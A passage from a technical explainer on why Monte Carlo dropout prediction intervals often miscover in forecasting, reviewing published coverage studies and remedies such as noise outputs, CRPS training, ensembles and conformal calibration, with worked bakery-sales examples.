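Despite the infinite divergence, the intervals can still have good coverage if the 1,024 curves lie close enough to the truth and differ by the right amount, because adding noise to the curves gives a continuous predictive distribution. Le Folgoc and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that people choose the dropout rate by hand, often to maximize accuracy. The rate that gives the best average forecast may not give the right spread.

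Another explanation for narrow intervals is that variational inference generally underestimates uncertainty. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives this reason for MC dropout's narrow intervals and its high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The argument is sound for mean-field methods, which give each weight its own independent normal distribution. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, the best such approximation gives each a standard deviation only 44% of the correct one. But mean-field methods fit these standard deviations, which dropout at a fixed rate can't do. Verdoja and Kyrki's example shows that dropout's spread can also be far too large, so we can't conclude that its intervals are too narrow just because it is a variational method.

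### Forecasts several steps ahead

Suppose daily sales of rye tend to stay above or below average for a while. If $y_t$ is the difference from average on day $t$, then

$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. This is an autoregression with coefficient 0.9. A forecaster who knows the coefficient exactly still can't foresee the noise on any of the days ahead. The error $h$ days ahead is $\varepsilon_{t+h} + 0.9\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + 0.9^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}$, and its variance is

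$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.9^{2h}}{1-0.9^2}.$$

At ten days this is 4.62σ², so the standard deviation is 2.15σ. A network trained to forecast one day ahead gives a noise estimate for one day ahead. If the forecaster feeds its forecasts back in to reach later days and adds that same noise at every horizon, the 95% intervals cover less and less:

| Days ahead | Standard deviation of error | Coverage with one-day noise |
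|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 95% |
| 2 | 1.35σ | 85% |
| 3 | 1.57σ | 79% |
| 5 | 1.85σ | 71% |
| 10 | 2.15σ | 64% |

The dropout spread may not make up the difference. If each pass has a slightly different coefficient $\phi$, its forecast for day $h$ is $\phi^h y_t$. When sales equal their average, $y_t$ is zero, so every pass forecasts the average at every horizon. The dropout spread is then zero, although sales over the next ten days are far from certain.

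Like the missing noise, this is a mistake in using the method. A forecaster can get the right variance here by adding random noise to each day's value before feeding it back in, or by training the network to forecast day 10 directly and estimating the noise from its ten-day errors. Training one network to forecast all ten days at once with a single value of $\tau$ only partly fixes the problem. The best single noise variance is the average over the ten horizons, 3.29σ², and the intervals then cover 99.96% of outcomes one day ahead and 90% ten days ahead.

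### When the intervals are too wide

In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, the standard deviation of the dropout passes is proportional to the forecast. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, it is 2.2% of the forecast. For a large bakery that sells 1,000 loaves a day with a noise standard deviation of 10 loaves, the passes have a standard deviation of 22 loaves. A 95% interval based on the passes alone extends 44 loaves either side of the mean and covers nearly every outcome, though about 20 loaves would be enough. Adding the noise widens the interval to 48 loaves either side.

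In that example, the passes alone cover at least 95% whenever the ratio of the noise to the average is below about $\sqrt{p/(K(1-p))}$. Small layers, high dropout rates and series with little noise and a high average therefore make the intervals too wide. Verdoja and Kyrki found that the spread also grew with the output in non-linear networks with no noise in the data and no bias in the last layer. Adding non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the effect, so they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods in engineering, also notes that MC dropout's uncertainty can increase for data of large magnitude and differ in scale between datasets.

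Dropping inputs can also widen intervals. Suppose the bakery's network has a single input, and passes that keep it forecast 40 loaves more than passes that drop it. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the masks on that input give a standard deviation of $40\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 12$ loaves, however much data the network was trained on. Foong and colleagues prove that, at any depth, a network with dropout on its inputs can't have small variance at both of two input values whose average forecasts are very different.

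Counting model uncertainty twice also makes intervals too wide, though by less. Errors on held-out days contain both the noise and the network's own mistakes. If the forecaster estimates the noise from those errors and then adds the variance of the dropout passes, the rye intervals use a variance of 18.25 + 2.25 = 20.5 instead of 18.25 and cover 96.2% of outcomes.

Both kinds of error occur on real data. *Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among networks trained on standard regression datasets with various uncertainty methods, some had variances that were too small and others had variances that were too large. Both errors can also occur in one forecaster's intervals. If dropout gives nearly the same spread on ordinary days and on holidays, when errors are larger, and the forecaster tunes $\tau$ until overall coverage is 95%, the intervals will be too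 wide on ordinary days and too narrow on holidays, like the constant interval in the tourist-season example.

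## Coverage measured in experiments

Published tests of MC dropout intervals are hard to compare because they differ in whether the intervals include observation noise and in whether coverage is measured for single outcomes or whole paths of outcomes.

### Uber's trip forecasts

In 2017, Zhu and Laptev at Uber ran an early test on a recurrent network, forecasting the next day's completed trips in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. Of their four years of daily data, they used the first three for training, the next four months for validation and the last eight months for testing. An encoder with two LSTM layers, of 128 and 32 units, condensed the previous 28 days into a short list of numbers. Three ordinary layers then produced the forecast from that list and information about holidays. The dropout rate was 5% in every layer, with Gal's repeated masks in the LSTM layers, and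 each forecast used a few hundred passes.

Instead of deriving the noise from an arbitrary prior length-scale, Zhu and Laptev estimated it from the errors on the $V$ validation examples:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(y_v - \hat f(x_v)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained network with dropout switched off. Each validation error combines the noise in that outcome with the network's own mistake. The network never saw these outcomes in training, so the two parts are unrelated and their variances add. If the network is right on average, then

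$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \sigma^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat f),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)$ is how much the forecast would vary between training sets, averaged over the validation examples. This term shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, but with any finite amount the estimate is too large on average, which Zhu and Laptev regard as erring on the conservative side. They then add the variance of the passes to $\hat\sigma^2$, so model uncertainty enters twice.

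They measured the coverage of 95% intervals for three versions of the method:

| Source of the spread | Average of eight cities | Lowest (Chicago) | Highest (Boston) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction layers only | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The full method's average coverage is almost exactly 95%, but the cities differ more than chance would explain. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of days out of 263, so the standard error for one city is about 1.3 points if the days are independent. Chicago is more than three standard errors below 95% and Boston is more than three above. Boston also had the largest average percentage error of the eight cities, so its intervals were probably very wide, but Zhu and Laptev do not report widths.

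"Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber" attributes the jump in coverage from 78% to 91% to model misspecification, meaning test inputs unlike the training data, which dropout in the encoder is supposed to capture. The coverage figures can't confirm this, because dropout in more layers widens the intervals whatever the reason for the errors. Better evidence is that the model predicted a much larger spread for New Year's Eve than for five other holidays. In Uber's experience, New Year's Eve is usually the hardest day to predict.

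The passes alone covered a surprisingly high 90.6%. If the forecast errors were normally distributed, the passes had a standard deviation about 85% as large as that of the errors, which leaves little of the error for noise to explain. Adding a noise estimate as large as the errors should then have raised coverage to about 99%. It rose to only 95.2%, so the test errors were probably larger than the validation errors, or included more extreme days than a normal distribution allows. The good average coverage may therefore be partly due to faults that offset each other.

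Uber used the intervals to detect anomalies, where an interval that is too narrow causes false alarms. On 100 hand-labelled metrics, the system caught all 17 real anomalies and raised four false alarms.

### Intervals that must contain a whole path

A baker planning a week's deliveries may want every day's sales to fall inside that day's interval. Joint coverage is the share of forecasts for which this happens. High joint coverage is much harder to achieve than high coverage at one horizon. If errors on different days were independent, correct 90% intervals would contain all 5 outcomes 59% of the time, all 10 outcomes 35% of the time and all 50 outcomes 0.5% of the time. These figures are higher when errors tend to occur together.

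*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) used an LSTM with MC dropout as a baseline and measured its joint coverage against a 90% target. The paper's conformal method sets interval widths from errors on held-out data. The paper also tested a simpler version that aims for 90% coverage at each step separately. This version is the fairest comparison for dropout because its intervals have about the right coverage at each step and are also scored on joint coverage.

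| Data | Steps ahead | Joint coverage, MC dropout | Joint coverage, 90% at each step from held-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts of intensive-care patients | 2 | 40.2% | 89.0% |
| Electrical brain signals (EEG) | 10 | 3.3% | 59.4% |
| Daily COVID-19 cases in UK districts | 50 | 0.0% | 55.5% |

Joint coverage also limits the average coverage per step. Every path that fails contains at least one miss, so with joint coverage $J$ over $H$ steps, the average is at most $1 - (1-J)/H$. For the blood counts this limit is 70%, well short of 90% however the errors depend on each other. For the brain signals it is 90.3%, so joint coverage of 3.3% is possible even with 90% coverage at each step. The comparison with 59.4% shows that the dropout intervals were too narrow.

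The main text doesn't specify the dropout rate, the number of passes or whether the intervals included noise. The widths suggest that they didn't, or that the noise was far too small. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues also simulated series in which they controlled the noise, trained on 2,000 of them and forecast five steps from the previous 15. In one set, the noise grew along each series. When they made its variance five times as large, the conformal intervals widened from 19.8 to 49.0 on average, and the dropout intervals only from 3.0 to 4.2. The dropout spread hardly responded to the noise, much as in Verdoja and Kyrki's one-constant network. Joint coverage for dropout was at most 2.5% in the set with growing noise and between 4.2% and 5.6% in the set with constant noise.

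English and Lippert (2024), in *Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series*, also tested joint coverage with a 90% target. MC dropout reached 0.79 and 0.43 on two simulated datasets and 0.00 on UK COVID-19 cases. Each simulated forecast covers 24 steps with two values per step, and a region counts as a success only if it contains all 48 values. If the region consists of a separate interval for each value, joint coverage of 0.79 is compatible with average coverage from 79% to 99.6% per value, so it does not show that the intervals covered 79% of individual values instead of 90%.

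The difference between 0.79 and 0.43 is more informative. The two datasets differ in the standard deviation of the added noise, 0.01 in one and 0.05 in the other. A method built for joint regions scored 0.91 and 0.89 on them, so it was possible to cover the noisier data. English and Lippert do not state the dropout rate, the number of passes or whether they added noise to the dropout forecasts.

Their COVID-19 forecasts ran for 10 days and those of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues for 50, and dropout intervals never contained a whole path in either study. The two results are not fully independent evidence, because both concern UK case counts. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues chose data that are hard to forecast, since the forecast period contains a wave of infections that began at a different time in each district. Still, conformal recurrent networks reached coverage of 0.87 and 0.90 on these tasks.

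### Intervals from the passes alone

Two larger studies state how they built their intervals, and both left out the noise. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, tested three recent non-recurrent forecasting networks on 12 standard datasets, including weather, solar power and road traffic. Each network took 96 time steps as input and forecast the next 96. They ran 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.3 and used the 5% and 95% quantiles as a 90% interval.

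Coverage averaged 34% over the 36 combinations of network and dataset, and ranged from 19.0% to 59.7%. In one traffic dataset, the intervals for the worst series contained 0.4% of outcomes. If the errors were normal, average coverage of 34% means that the standard deviation across dropout passes was about 27% of the standard deviation of the errors, so the passes accounted for only about 7% of the error variance.

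Part of the shortfall could come from changes in the data between training and testing, which would hurt any method. Huang and Qiu also retrained the same networks to output the 5% and 95% quantiles directly, and those intervals covered between 75.9% and 90.4% of outcomes. The same changes in the data affected these intervals, so most of the dropout shortfall must have another source. On one dataset, the dropout intervals from one network were 0.29 wide on average, compared with 1.49 for the directly trained ones.

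The other study concerns ordinary regression, where examples have no time order. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, used nine of the ten datasets on which Gal and Ghahramani had tested MC dropout. They tuned each network by validation error, ran 200 passes and took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as a 95% interval. Coverage averaged 60%. With dropout only in the last layer, coverage averaged 18% and never exceeded 27%.

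Their study also includes an ensemble of 40 separately trained networks, whose intervals come from the quantiles of the 40 forecasts, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), another approximate Bayesian method. The SVI intervals covered between 91% and 98% of outcomes, so their widths are a rough guide to how wide the dropout intervals should have been. On the power plant data, for example, SVI covered 96.3%. If its errors were normal, its intervals reached 2.08 standard deviations either side of the forecast. The dropout intervals were 34% as wide, so they would reach 0.70 standard deviations and cover 52% if the dropout network's errors were the same size. They actually covered 43%. The table repeats this calculation for every dataset.

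| Dataset | Dropout coverage | Dropout width as a share of SVI width | Coverage that this width predicts | Ensemble coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 60% | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| Concrete strength | 73% | 68% | 84% | 59% |
| Energy use of buildings | 80% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 80% | 74% | 88% | 67% |
| Naval propulsion | 92% | 89% | 96% | 80% |
| Power plant output | 43% | 34% | 52% | 40% |
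| Protein structure | 38% | 31% | 48% | 41% |
| Wine quality | 36% | 29% | 37% | 39% |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 39% | 83% | 95% | 92% |

On eight of the nine datasets, the coverage predicted from interval width was within 11 percentage points of the measured coverage, so narrow intervals explain most of the shortfall. The ensemble averaged 63% coverage, hardly better than dropout, even though its members were trained from different random starts and so captured differences between trained networks that dropout on one network leaves out. Both the ensemble and dropout intervals left out observation noise, which helps explain why they were narrow.

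The yacht data are the exception. The ensemble's intervals covered 92% without a noise term, even though they were narrower than the dropout intervals, which covered 39%. Missing noise can't explain this difference. The dropout network must have made larger errors than the ensemble, or its intervals must have been narrow on the examples where its errors were large.

In earlier work, Gal and Ghahramani tuned a noise term on validation data and found that MC dropout gave the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Their results differ from those of Kompa and colleagues partly because the two studies used different measures, but probably more because of the noise term.

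### Results at or above the nominal level

Not every study found narrow intervals. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, included noise and varied the dropout rate. They simulated 1,500 observations with five inputs and a noise standard deviation of 1, trained a network with a single layer of five units on 1,200 of them and tested it on the other 300. With 70 passes, the results were:

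| Dropout rate | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 96% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 99% | 100% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 98% | 99% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 6.6 |

(The paper lists the share of outcomes outside each interval, so its figure for a 95% interval that covers 96% is 0.04.)

Calvo-Pardo and colleagues conclude that MC dropout gives correct intervals only if the dropout rate is right, and that the rate with the lowest test error is a good choice. They cite 2017 simulations by Levasseur and colleagues, which also found that coverage depends on tuning the rate. In the table, the rate with the lowest error does have nearly correct coverage. But the table includes only one simulated process and five rates, and Le Folgoc and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the most accurate rate will generally produce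 the right spread.

The test was also unlikely to detect undercoverage, because Calvo-Pardo and colleagues estimated the noise from errors on the same test outcomes they used to measure coverage. If those errors are normal, an interval extending 1.96 times their typical size either side of the prediction contains about 95% of them by construction, and adding the variance across dropout passes can only widen it. In a second simulation, the dropout network's mean squared error was about 20, against 3 to 6 for two kinds of ensemble, but its 95% intervals still covered 96% of outcomes. The noise variance in that simulation was only 0.49, so the intervals were several times wider than a good forecaster would need.

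The excess coverage at high dropout rates is consistent with Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, in which the standard deviation across passes grows with the dropout rate. For a layer of five units, it is 3% of the forecast at a rate of 0.5% and 21% at a rate of 20%. Larger layers are less sensitive to the rate, which may be why Zhu and Laptev found that their uncertainty estimates stayed fairly stable over a range of rates.

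Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai (2025) report good intervals even without a noise term. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Neural Networks for Forecasting Sinusoidal Time Series*, they compared MC dropout with a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that forecasts from past values, past errors and the seasonal pattern. They used six simulated series with a yearly cycle and an upward trend, and a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. Their non-recurrent network read the last 12 values, forecast the next one and fed its forecasts back in to reach later dates. The intervals were the mean of 20,000 passes plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai conclude that the dropout intervals were more reliable than the ARIMA model's, and that the network's point forecasts were more accurate.

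This doesn't contradict the explanation of undercoverage by missing noise, because the dropout rates were unusually high. The best network for the simplest series had five layers, with rates that fell from 0.6 in the first to 0.2 in the last, which had 30 units. In the one-constant network, a single layer of that size and rate gives passes a standard deviation of 9% of the forecast. The simulated series start around 10 and rise, so the standard deviation would be 0.9 or more before counting the other four layers, compared with the network's typical error of 1.5. A spread that large can make up for the missing noise, but the same settings might fail on a series with a different level.

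The comparison is also small. Each simulated test period contains about 60 observations, so the standard error of 95% coverage would be 2.8 percentage points even if the errors were independent, and errors are correlated when forecasts use earlier forecasts as inputs. The study describes a training set and a test set but no separate validation data for choosing among the many networks tried. If the test set was also used to choose the network, the results are biased in the network's favour.

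### How much of the undercoverage comes from missing noise

The table puts the designs side by side. Coverage is the range over datasets, cities or settings, and "joint" marks results for whole paths.

| Study | Network | Dropout rate | Passes | Noise included | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Laptev, dropout in all layers | LSTM encoder | 5% | A few hundred | No | 95% | 80–96% |
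| Zhu and Laptev, full method | LSTM encoder | 5% | A few hundred | Yes, from validation errors | 95% | 90–99% |
| Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, real data | LSTM | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not in main text | 90%, joint | 0–40% |
| English and Lippert | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 90%, joint | 0–79% |
| Huang and Qiu | Three non-recurrent networks | 30% | 100 | No | 90% | 19–60% |
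| Kompa and colleagues, dropout in all layers | Feed-forward | Not in main text | 200 | No | 95% | 36–92% |
| Calvo-Pardo and colleagues | Feed-forward | 0.5–20% | 30–70 | Yes, from test errors | 95% | 96–100% |

Three of these studies report coverage for intervals that certainly came from the dropout passes alone. Together they include 70 combinations of network and dataset or of method and city, and coverage was below the nominal level in 68 of them. The two exceptions are Boston and San Francisco in the Uber study. The 70 cases are not independent, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be a coincidence. When the intervals also included noise, coverage was close to or above the nominal level, except in Chicago, where it was 90.5%.

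This makes missing noise the most common known cause of undercoverage, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the noise accounts for. Only Zhu and Laptev measured the same forecasts with and without the noise. Adding it raised coverage by 4.6 points, while adding dropout in the encoder raised it by 12.4. These gains depend on the order in which they added the two. If the errors were normal, adding the same noise to the version with dropout only in the prediction layers would have raised coverage from 78% to about 90%, a gain of 11 points.

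The noise estimate also includes the network's own errors, so adding it would correct average coverage even if the real fault were a dropout spread that is too small. The Uber result therefore shows that the correction works on average, but gives less information about which part was missing. The ensemble results from Kompa and colleagues are better evidence of the cause, and they suggest it was missing noise on most of their datasets, though not on the yacht data.

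There is little evidence for recurrent networks. Of the studies above, only the Uber study both used an LSTM and reported whether its intervals included noise. Some other papers publish intervals without measuring their coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Energy Consumption Forecasting Using LSTM Networks with Monte Carlo Dropout* (Azam, Sahar and colleagues, 2025) forecasts hourly electricity use. Its abstract describes 95% intervals and compares point errors with those of older methods, but it doesn't report coverage.

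None of the studies in the table reports CRPS alongside coverage, so the effect of a wrong spread on CRPS has to be estimated from the formula for normal errors. The intervals in Huang and Qiu's test, which covered 34% on average, correspond to a CRPS about 19% higher than the same forecasts would have with the right spread. For the three Uber versions, the increases would be about 4%, 0.6% and almost zero.

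## Ways to correct the intervals

Zhu and Laptev at Uber added noise estimated from held-out errors, which corrects the average width of the intervals. But this method adds the same amount of noise to every day's forecast and does not change the dropout spread. Other remedies change the network's outputs, its training or the finished intervals.

### A second output for the noise

The bakery's sales may be harder to predict on Saturdays than on Tuesdays. To allow for this, Kendall and Gal give the network two outputs, the forecast $\hat y$ and the logarithm of the noise variance, $s = \log \sigma^2$. Training minimizes

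$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-s_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{1}{2}\,s_i\right]$$

plus weight decay. Nobody has to label the days as noisy or quiet. Take a group of days that look alike to the network, with average squared error $E$. Their loss, $\frac12 e^{-s}E+\frac12 s$, is lowest when $e^s = E$, so the second output learns the size of the errors on such days. The term $\frac12 s$ stops the network from lowering its loss by forecasting infinite noise. The network outputs a logarithm because any number is then valid and the formula never divides by zero.

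Each dropout pass now gives a forecast $f_t$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. The predictive variance is the variance of the forecasts plus the average of the noise variances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\Big)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 loaves on Saturdays and 2 on Tuesdays, and the predictions from the dropout passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 on both days. The correct combined standard deviations are 6.2 and 2.5 loaves. A single noise variance of 20, the average of the two days' variances, gives a combined standard deviation of 4.7 on both days, so the 95% intervals cover 87% of Saturdays and nearly every Tuesday. A network that forecasts ten days at once can also output a separate variance for each day, so the intervals can widen with the horizon.

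Serpell, Araya and colleagues (2020) reached the same combination by starting instead with a popular network that outputs a mean and a variance. They objected that this network ignores model uncertainty, so they added MC dropout to produce prediction intervals for seven energy series.

This correction requires one more output and a new training run. Its main weakness is that it estimates the noise from training errors. If the network overfits, and its errors on the training days have a standard deviation of 3 loaves when the real noise is 4, the rye intervals cover only 88% of outcomes. The training errors also include the variation between masks, so adding the variance of the passes counts that variation twice. This widens the intervals, but by less than overfitting narrows them. The dropout part of the variance still doesn't depend on how much data the network was trained on.

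### Choosing the dropout rate

At a fixed dropout rate, the data barely affect the spread of the passes. A forecaster can therefore train the network once at each of several rates, estimate the noise for each, and choose the rate whose intervals score best on validation days. The forecaster then has to measure the final coverage on later days that were not used to choose the rate.

Coverage is a bad score for making the choice. Because a mixture of infinite and empty intervals can reach any target, Huang and Qiu also want each outcome's own probability of falling inside its interval to be close to the nominal level. With dropout, the likelier problem is a high rate that makes the forecasts worse and the intervals wide enough to hide it. In this made-up example, all quantities except coverage are in loaves:

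| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of errors | Spread | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 92% | 96 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 26 | 26 | 95% | 122 | 14.7 |

A dropout rate of 10% does better on both proper scores than 50%, the rate that choosing by coverage would select. Widening the intervals from the 10% rate by a ninth would correct them. With only 200 validation days, which rate comes closest to 95% coverage also depends partly on chance.

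The interval score and the log score are better criteria for choosing the dropout rate. The CRPS is also proper, but it responds so weakly to the spread that the rate with the best CRPS is usually the one with the most accurate point predictions.

A tuned dropout rate suits only the network and series it was tuned on. In Verdoja and Kyrki's one-constant network, the spread grows with the forecast and shrinks as the layer gets larger, so the baker would have to retune the rate if they added units or if sales doubled. One rate for all days also can't make the spread larger for the first festival on record.

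### Training the passes with the CRPS

Squared error rewards passes for agreeing with each other. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, blame this for the narrow ensembles that earlier researchers got when they used dropout to forecast the weather. Their remedy is to keep dropout and change the loss. They trained a global weather network with a dropout rate of 10% in two stages:

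1. Minimize the absolute error of single forecasts for 100 epochs (complete runs through the training data). For a point forecast, absolute error equals the CRPS, so this stage already points towards the next one.
2. For 8 more epochs, run the network twice on each example with different masks and minimize the fair CRPS estimate for the two outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

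This loss is zero if the outcome falls between the two passes' forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer forecast. If the passes forecast 95 and 108 loaves and the bakery sells 130, the loss is 22. Moving the forecasts apart makes the outcome more likely to fall between them, but the masks are random, so training can't guarantee one forecast on each side. If the forecasts vary too much, both often land on the same side, far from the outcome. Averaged over many masks and days, the loss is lowest when the forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes.

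The passes therefore have to reproduce the observation noise as well as the model uncertainty. Their spread no longer measures model uncertainty alone, and adding a separate noise term would count the noise twice. In this case, the second training stage took only 15% of the training compute, and the resulting model's CRPS was about as good as that of GenCast, a leading AI weather model.

Weather researchers check such ensembles with the spread-error ratio $r$, which they call the spread-skill ratio. They estimate it by dividing the ensemble's spread by the root mean squared error of its mean, so a value above 1 means too much spread (*Ensemble Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Sea Surface Temperature Forecasting*, 2026). The mean of $M$ passes has sampling error of its own, so without a correction even a perfect ensemble has a ratio of $\sqrt{M/(M+1)}$, or 0.95 with ten passes.

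Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, used the same kind of training on networks with less than a tenth as many parameters. The corrected spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99 over forecasts of one to ten days in both test years. Cheon added a third stage that trained the network on forecasts made by feeding its output back in for up to 72 hours. Without this stage, the CRPS was 2.8% worse. Over three days, the spread grew most where the atmosphere was unstable, and its growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of instability, though the training did not specify this pattern.

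Results on simulated physical systems are less uniform. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate simulations of a swirling fluid, rising smoke, two reacting chemicals and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser. The simulations are deterministic, so there is almost no observation noise to leave out, and the spread should reflect only model uncertainty. The dropout rate was always 10%, with ten passes per forecast. The coverage gap in the table is the average absolute difference between empirical and nominal coverage, over nominal levels from 5% to 95%.

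| System | Spread-skill ratio, squared-error training | Spread-skill ratio, CRPS training | Coverage gap, squared-error training | Coverage gap, CRPS training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 1.05 | 2.16 | 7 points | 15 points |
| Rising smoke | 0.68 | 1.10 | 19 points | 9 points |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.93 | 1.55 | 6 points | 4 points |
| Quantum fluid | 0.98 | 0.84 | 4 points | 3 points |

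CRPS training made the spread too large on three systems and too small on the fourth. On the swirling fluid, the spread was more than twice as large as it should have been. Squared-error training has better values in the ratio columns on three of the four systems only because its spread happened to match much larger errors. On the swirling fluid, its errors were 17 times as large as those of the CRPS-trained network. Its CRPS was worse on all four systems, by a factor of 1.3 to 14.

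The fixed dropout rate is a likely reason for the excess spread. Dropout at 10% always adds randomness, which the network has to learn to cancel where the correct uncertainty is tiny. When Greenbury and colleagues replaced dropout with random inputs whose influence training could adjust, the ratio on the swirling fluid was 1.07 and the CRPS halved. The ratio can also mislead, because a few places with large errors can dominate it, while coverage counts every place equally. On the reacting chemicals, the ratio was 1.55 but the coverage gap was only 4 points.

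One way to reduce excess spread is to change the loss again. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025), a study on a simplified model of the atmosphere, multiplies the term that rewards spread by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For normal forecasts, the expected loss is then proportional to $\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}-\alpha r$, which is lowest at

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2-\alpha^2}}.$$

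With $\alpha = 0.9$, the modified loss is lowest when the spread is 0.82 times the correct one, so the loss is no longer proper. The forecaster therefore has to tune $\alpha$ on validation data, as with the dropout rate.

### Several networks

Dropout passes through one network don't capture the variation between networks trained from different random initial weights. The direct remedy is to train $K$ networks, run $N$ passes with each and pool all $KN$ outputs. The pooled outputs include the variance between networks, which widened the intervals of Djupskås and colleagues where data were scarce.

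Pooling the outputs of a few networks captures only some of the variance between networks. If the average forecasts of different networks have a variance of 4, the pooled outputs include on average 2.7 of it with three networks and 3.6 with ten.

Training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one. Rühling Cachay and colleagues reduced this by repeating only the CRPS stage, four times from the same first-stage network. Each repetition took about a tenth of the total training compute. For a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern, the four networks combined had a CRPS 3.4% lower than one network at one day ahead and 1.2% lower at ten days. Cheon pooled three networks that also shared their early training, and found that using only one made the CRPS 0.8% worse. Networks with a shared first stage probably differ less than networks trained separately from the start,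 so full retraining may bring larger gains.

Pooling the networks' predictions doesn't add observation noise, and without that noise the ensemble of Kompa and colleagues did hardly better than dropout. The forecaster has to add the noise unless each network learned it through a CRPS loss or a variance output.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration leaves the network alone and resizes its intervals, using errors on days the network has never seen. It can correct undercoverage from any cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. The split version, as Greenbury and colleagues apply it, has four steps:

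1. Keep $n$ past days out of training as calibration days.
2. For each calibration day, run the passes, compute their mean $\hat\mu_i$ and spread $\hat\sigma_i$, and record the score $s_i=|y_i-\hat\mu_i|/\hat\sigma_i$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level.
4. For a new day, issue the interval $\hat\mu \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma$.

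With 99 calibration days and a 95% interval, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose the baker uses the rye passes alone, with a spread of 1.5 loaves, but the errors have a standard deviation of 4.27. The threshold will be about 5.6 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 40 ± 8.4 loaves, the same as when the noise was included from the start.

If the new day's score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores, it is at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. These guarantees hold whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the network. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration days, because with fewer the rank in step 3 is larger than $n$.

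The guarantee holds only on average over all days. Interval width is proportional to the spread, so a misleading spread gives the wrong width. In the rye example, if the passes' spread doubles to 3 on one day while the noise stays the same, the calibrated interval extends 16.7 loaves either side of the forecast, although 9.8 would be correct. If the spread instead halves to 0.75, the interval covers only 70% of outcomes. Including an estimate of the noise in $\hat\sigma$ before calibrating prevents most of this error.

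Greenbury and colleagues calibrated their main networks, which used the adjustable random inputs instead of dropout, with about 100 extra simulations per system. Before calibration, 90% intervals over 100-step forecasts covered between 43% and 87% of outcomes, depending on the system. Afterwards, they covered 90–92% on three systems. For the reacting chemicals, they covered 99% of outcomes in the small test set and 92% in a separate set, where coverage ranged from 69% for simulations with maze-like patterns to 100% for another pattern. Calibration also made the typical interval for the chemicals 18 times as wide.

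Using fewer simulations barely affected coverage but made the intervals inefficient. With 9 to 18 simulations, the threshold for a 90% interval is the largest score. On three systems, the interval score was then up to twice as high as with 100 simulations, and on the chemicals it was 8 to 24 times as high.

### Why time series break the guarantee

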